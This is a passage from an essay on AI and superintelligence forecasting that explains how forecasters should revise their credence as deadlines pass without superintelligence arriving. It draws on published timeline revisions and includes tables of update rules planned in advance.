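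Those dates already look too late, since models will reach month-long tasks in the autumn of 2027 if the current trend continues. The calculation also assumed that only computing power drives algorithmic progress, and METR's assessment of Anthropic makes that assumption less plausible.

If a shortage slowed progress, the missed deadline would be weaker evidence against the fast view. If progress ran at half speed throughout the decade, the ten years to 2036 would count as only five, and the observer should give the fast view 34% credence instead of 15%. But if the shortage continued, the next ten years would also count as only five, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2046 would be 26%, only slightly more than the 22% without a shortage.

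If computing power kept growing but models stopped improving, the most likely reason would be a missing idea. 80,000 Hours notes that advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer have occurred roughly once every ten years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next decade is 63%, and the chance of at least two is 26%, but nobody would know how many such advances superintelligence required. A long stall would also make investors less willing to pay for larger systems, which would further lower the yearly chance of superintelligence.

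The result that would count most against an intelligence explosion is AI taking over AI research without progress speeding up, because the conditions for the forecast would then have been met. Superintelligence might still be close, though. In the earlier example of a fading feedback loop, it arrived about eight years after AI took over the research. If AI took over at the end of 2030, the same delay would put superintelligence in early 2039.

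The longer superintelligence failed to follow AGI, though, the less likely it would be to arrive soon. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 25% chance that his demanding version of superintelligence will arrive within two years of AGI, 50% within ten, and 75% within fifty. By the conditional formula, if two years pass after AGI without superintelligence, its chance of arriving in the next eight is 25/75, or 33%. The yearly chance falls from about 13% in the first two years to 5% in the next eight, and to less than 2% in the forty after that.

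A deliberate pause would be the best reason to keep believing the fast view after the deadline passes. If governments stopped development for seven of the ten years, the observer would have seen only three years of real attempts. The observer should still give the fast view 44% credence, and the chance of arrival in the ten years after the pause would be 45%, assuming development resumed where it had stopped. That chance could be higher if chip factories had kept running, because developers would restart with far more computing power. If governments paused development because superintelligence looked close, the pause itself would also be evidence for the fast view.

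The official grade might also be wrong. Suppose the test had a 5% chance of missing a real superintelligence, perhaps because a company hid it. After a grade of "false", the observer should still give a 6% chance that superintelligence already exists, and their credence in the fast view should fall to 20% instead of 15%. If the best system had passed 31 of the forty domains, that result would be hardest to explain for people who had expected nothing like it for decades.

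### Honest updating or a moving deadline

Some changes to a forecast date are automatic. If a forecaster gives superintelligence the same chance of arriving each year, the median is always the same distance away, so the date moves one month later with every month that passes without superintelligence. Anyone could have calculated this shift in advance, so it isn't backtracking, though repeated changes can look like an attempt to avoid a test. Larger changes to the date need new evidence or a discovered mistake.

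The AI Futures Project has published enough of its forecasts to check. The table shows the medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI was slowing programmers down |
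| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later. The passage of time could explain nine months of that shift if he assumed a constant yearly chance, but the other 21 months or so needed another reason. The AI Futures Project gave dates, sources and reasons for most of these revisions, including some that made its earlier work look bad.

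The medians then moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need, at an 80% success rate, to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because the model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Readers can check the new doubling times against METR's data, but they can't check the lower requirement, which rests on Kokotajlo's judgment.

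Revisions in both directions are a good sign. A forecaster who expects that next year they will lower their probability of superintelligence arriving by 2036 should lower it today. So readers shouldn't be able to guess the direction of an honest forecaster's next revision. If every revision goes the same way, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly.

The project's record has weaknesses too. Its forecasters did not agree until August 2026, in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, that their dates would assume no deliberate slowdown, so forecasts from before and after then are not quite comparable. Lifland's median also moved four years later and then, by November, roughly seven years earlier, within twenty months, so the latest date will probably move again.

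A missed deadline can justify a large revision, as the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, the programming milestone, show. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo put a 90% chance on its arrival by April 2030. Lifland gave it 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. If it hasn't arrived by April 2030, the odds should shift toward Lifland's forecast by a factor of about 5, because his forecast gave that outcome a chance of about 50% and Kokotajlo's gave it 10%.

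But Lifland's median would also have to move a long way. Half of his probability would be gone, so his new median would be the date by which his original forecast reached 75%. Linear interpolation between the two later dates in his forecast gives 2055. He probably thought the early 2030s were likelier than the 2060s, so the actual date would be earlier, but the headline might still be that he had postponed the date by a decade or more, even though his August forecast already implied the change.

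In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, so its dates were not a deadline either. Someone who gave events only a 20% chance of moving that quickly loses little credibility if they don't. The odds shift by a factor of 1.25 toward a rival who had ruled out that pace.

### A plan of updates, written in advance

In 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people worried about AI catastrophe should seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today". One commenter objected that most people with short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would test few of their forecasts. The author also admitted not knowing how to define that phrase. Writing down how much each result would change the probability would solve both problems.

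Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out in late 2025 how its forecast would change with new evidence. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027, and the post gave that a 6% chance. If by June 2026 AI had made research engineers three times as fast and usually completed multi-week tasks, the probability would rise to about 15%, with a 50% chance of powerful AI by the start of 2031. If engineers were only 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026, and AI could do nearly day-long tasks, the post's forecast would move slightly later.

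The post also proposed calling Anthropic's forecast false if AI clearly couldn't automate AI research or most remote work by July 2027, but it warned against overinterpreting one missed forecast. It projected time horizons of 16 hours by the end of 2026, well below the 27 hours that METR reported in November. Redwood Research had said that somewhat faster progress than expected would mean earlier dates.

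A similar plan for the ten-year forecast can start from the observer who gives the fast view 60% credence. These are the probabilities if years pass without superintelligence or other news.

| At the end of | Credence in the fast view | Chance by the end of 2036 | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| 2028 | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| 2030 | 39% | 32% | 41% |
| 2033 | 25% | 15% | 30% |
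| 2036 | 15% | 0% | 22% |

The last two columns show how moving the deadline makes a failing forecast look better. In 2033, the probability of superintelligence within the next ten years is 30%, down from 57%, but the probability that it arrives by the original deadline is only 15%.

There will be other news, so the plan also needs rules for the most important results.

| At the end of | If | Then use |
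|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI alone does at least as well as a leading company's best research teams in a randomized trial | 70% by the end of 2036 |
| 2028 | AI does worse in that trial | 25% by the end of 2036 |
| 2030 | Computing power has grown half as fast since the end of 2028, and looks likely to continue that way | 23% by the end of 2036 |
| 2033 | AI has taken over AI research, but progress is not accelerating | 17% by the end of 2036, 46% in the next ten years |
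| 2036 | The grade is false, with no pause or shortage | 22% in the next ten years |
| 2036 | The grade is false after a decade at half speed, which continues | 26% in the next ten years |
| 2036 | The grade is false after a seven-year pause, which has ended | 45% in the next ten years |
| 2036 | The grade is "partly met" | About 50% in the next ten years |

The figures for 2028 use the earlier guesses that AI would have a 75% chance of passing the trial if superintelligence is coming soon and a 15% chance if it isn't. If nobody runs the trial, the forecast stays at 45%. The observer gives AI about a 45% chance of passing. The forecast would be 70% after a pass and 25% after a failure, and the average weighted by the chance of each result is again 45%. If the possible updates in a plan don't average out to the current forecast, the forecaster should change either the updates or the forecast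 now.

The rule for 2030 assumes that slower growth in computing power halves the speed of progress. The two slow years then count as one year of progress, which helps the fast view, but the six years left before the deadline count as only three.

If AI has taken over all AI research by 2033 but nothing has accelerated, the observer might have to abandon both views, since the takeover would be very surprising on the slow view and the lack of acceleration would be hard to explain on the fast one. The plan then assumes a steady 6% chance of superintelligence each year, which is a guess. For a "partly met" grade, it uses Alexander's estimate of even odds that superintelligence follows AGI within ten years.

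The plan, like the grading criteria, should be published with a date. Forecasters should replace the 60%, 20% and 1% with their own numbers before 2028. Anyone who adds a new view in 2034, after the old ones have failed, should give it no credit for explaining earlier years, because they designed it to fit those years.
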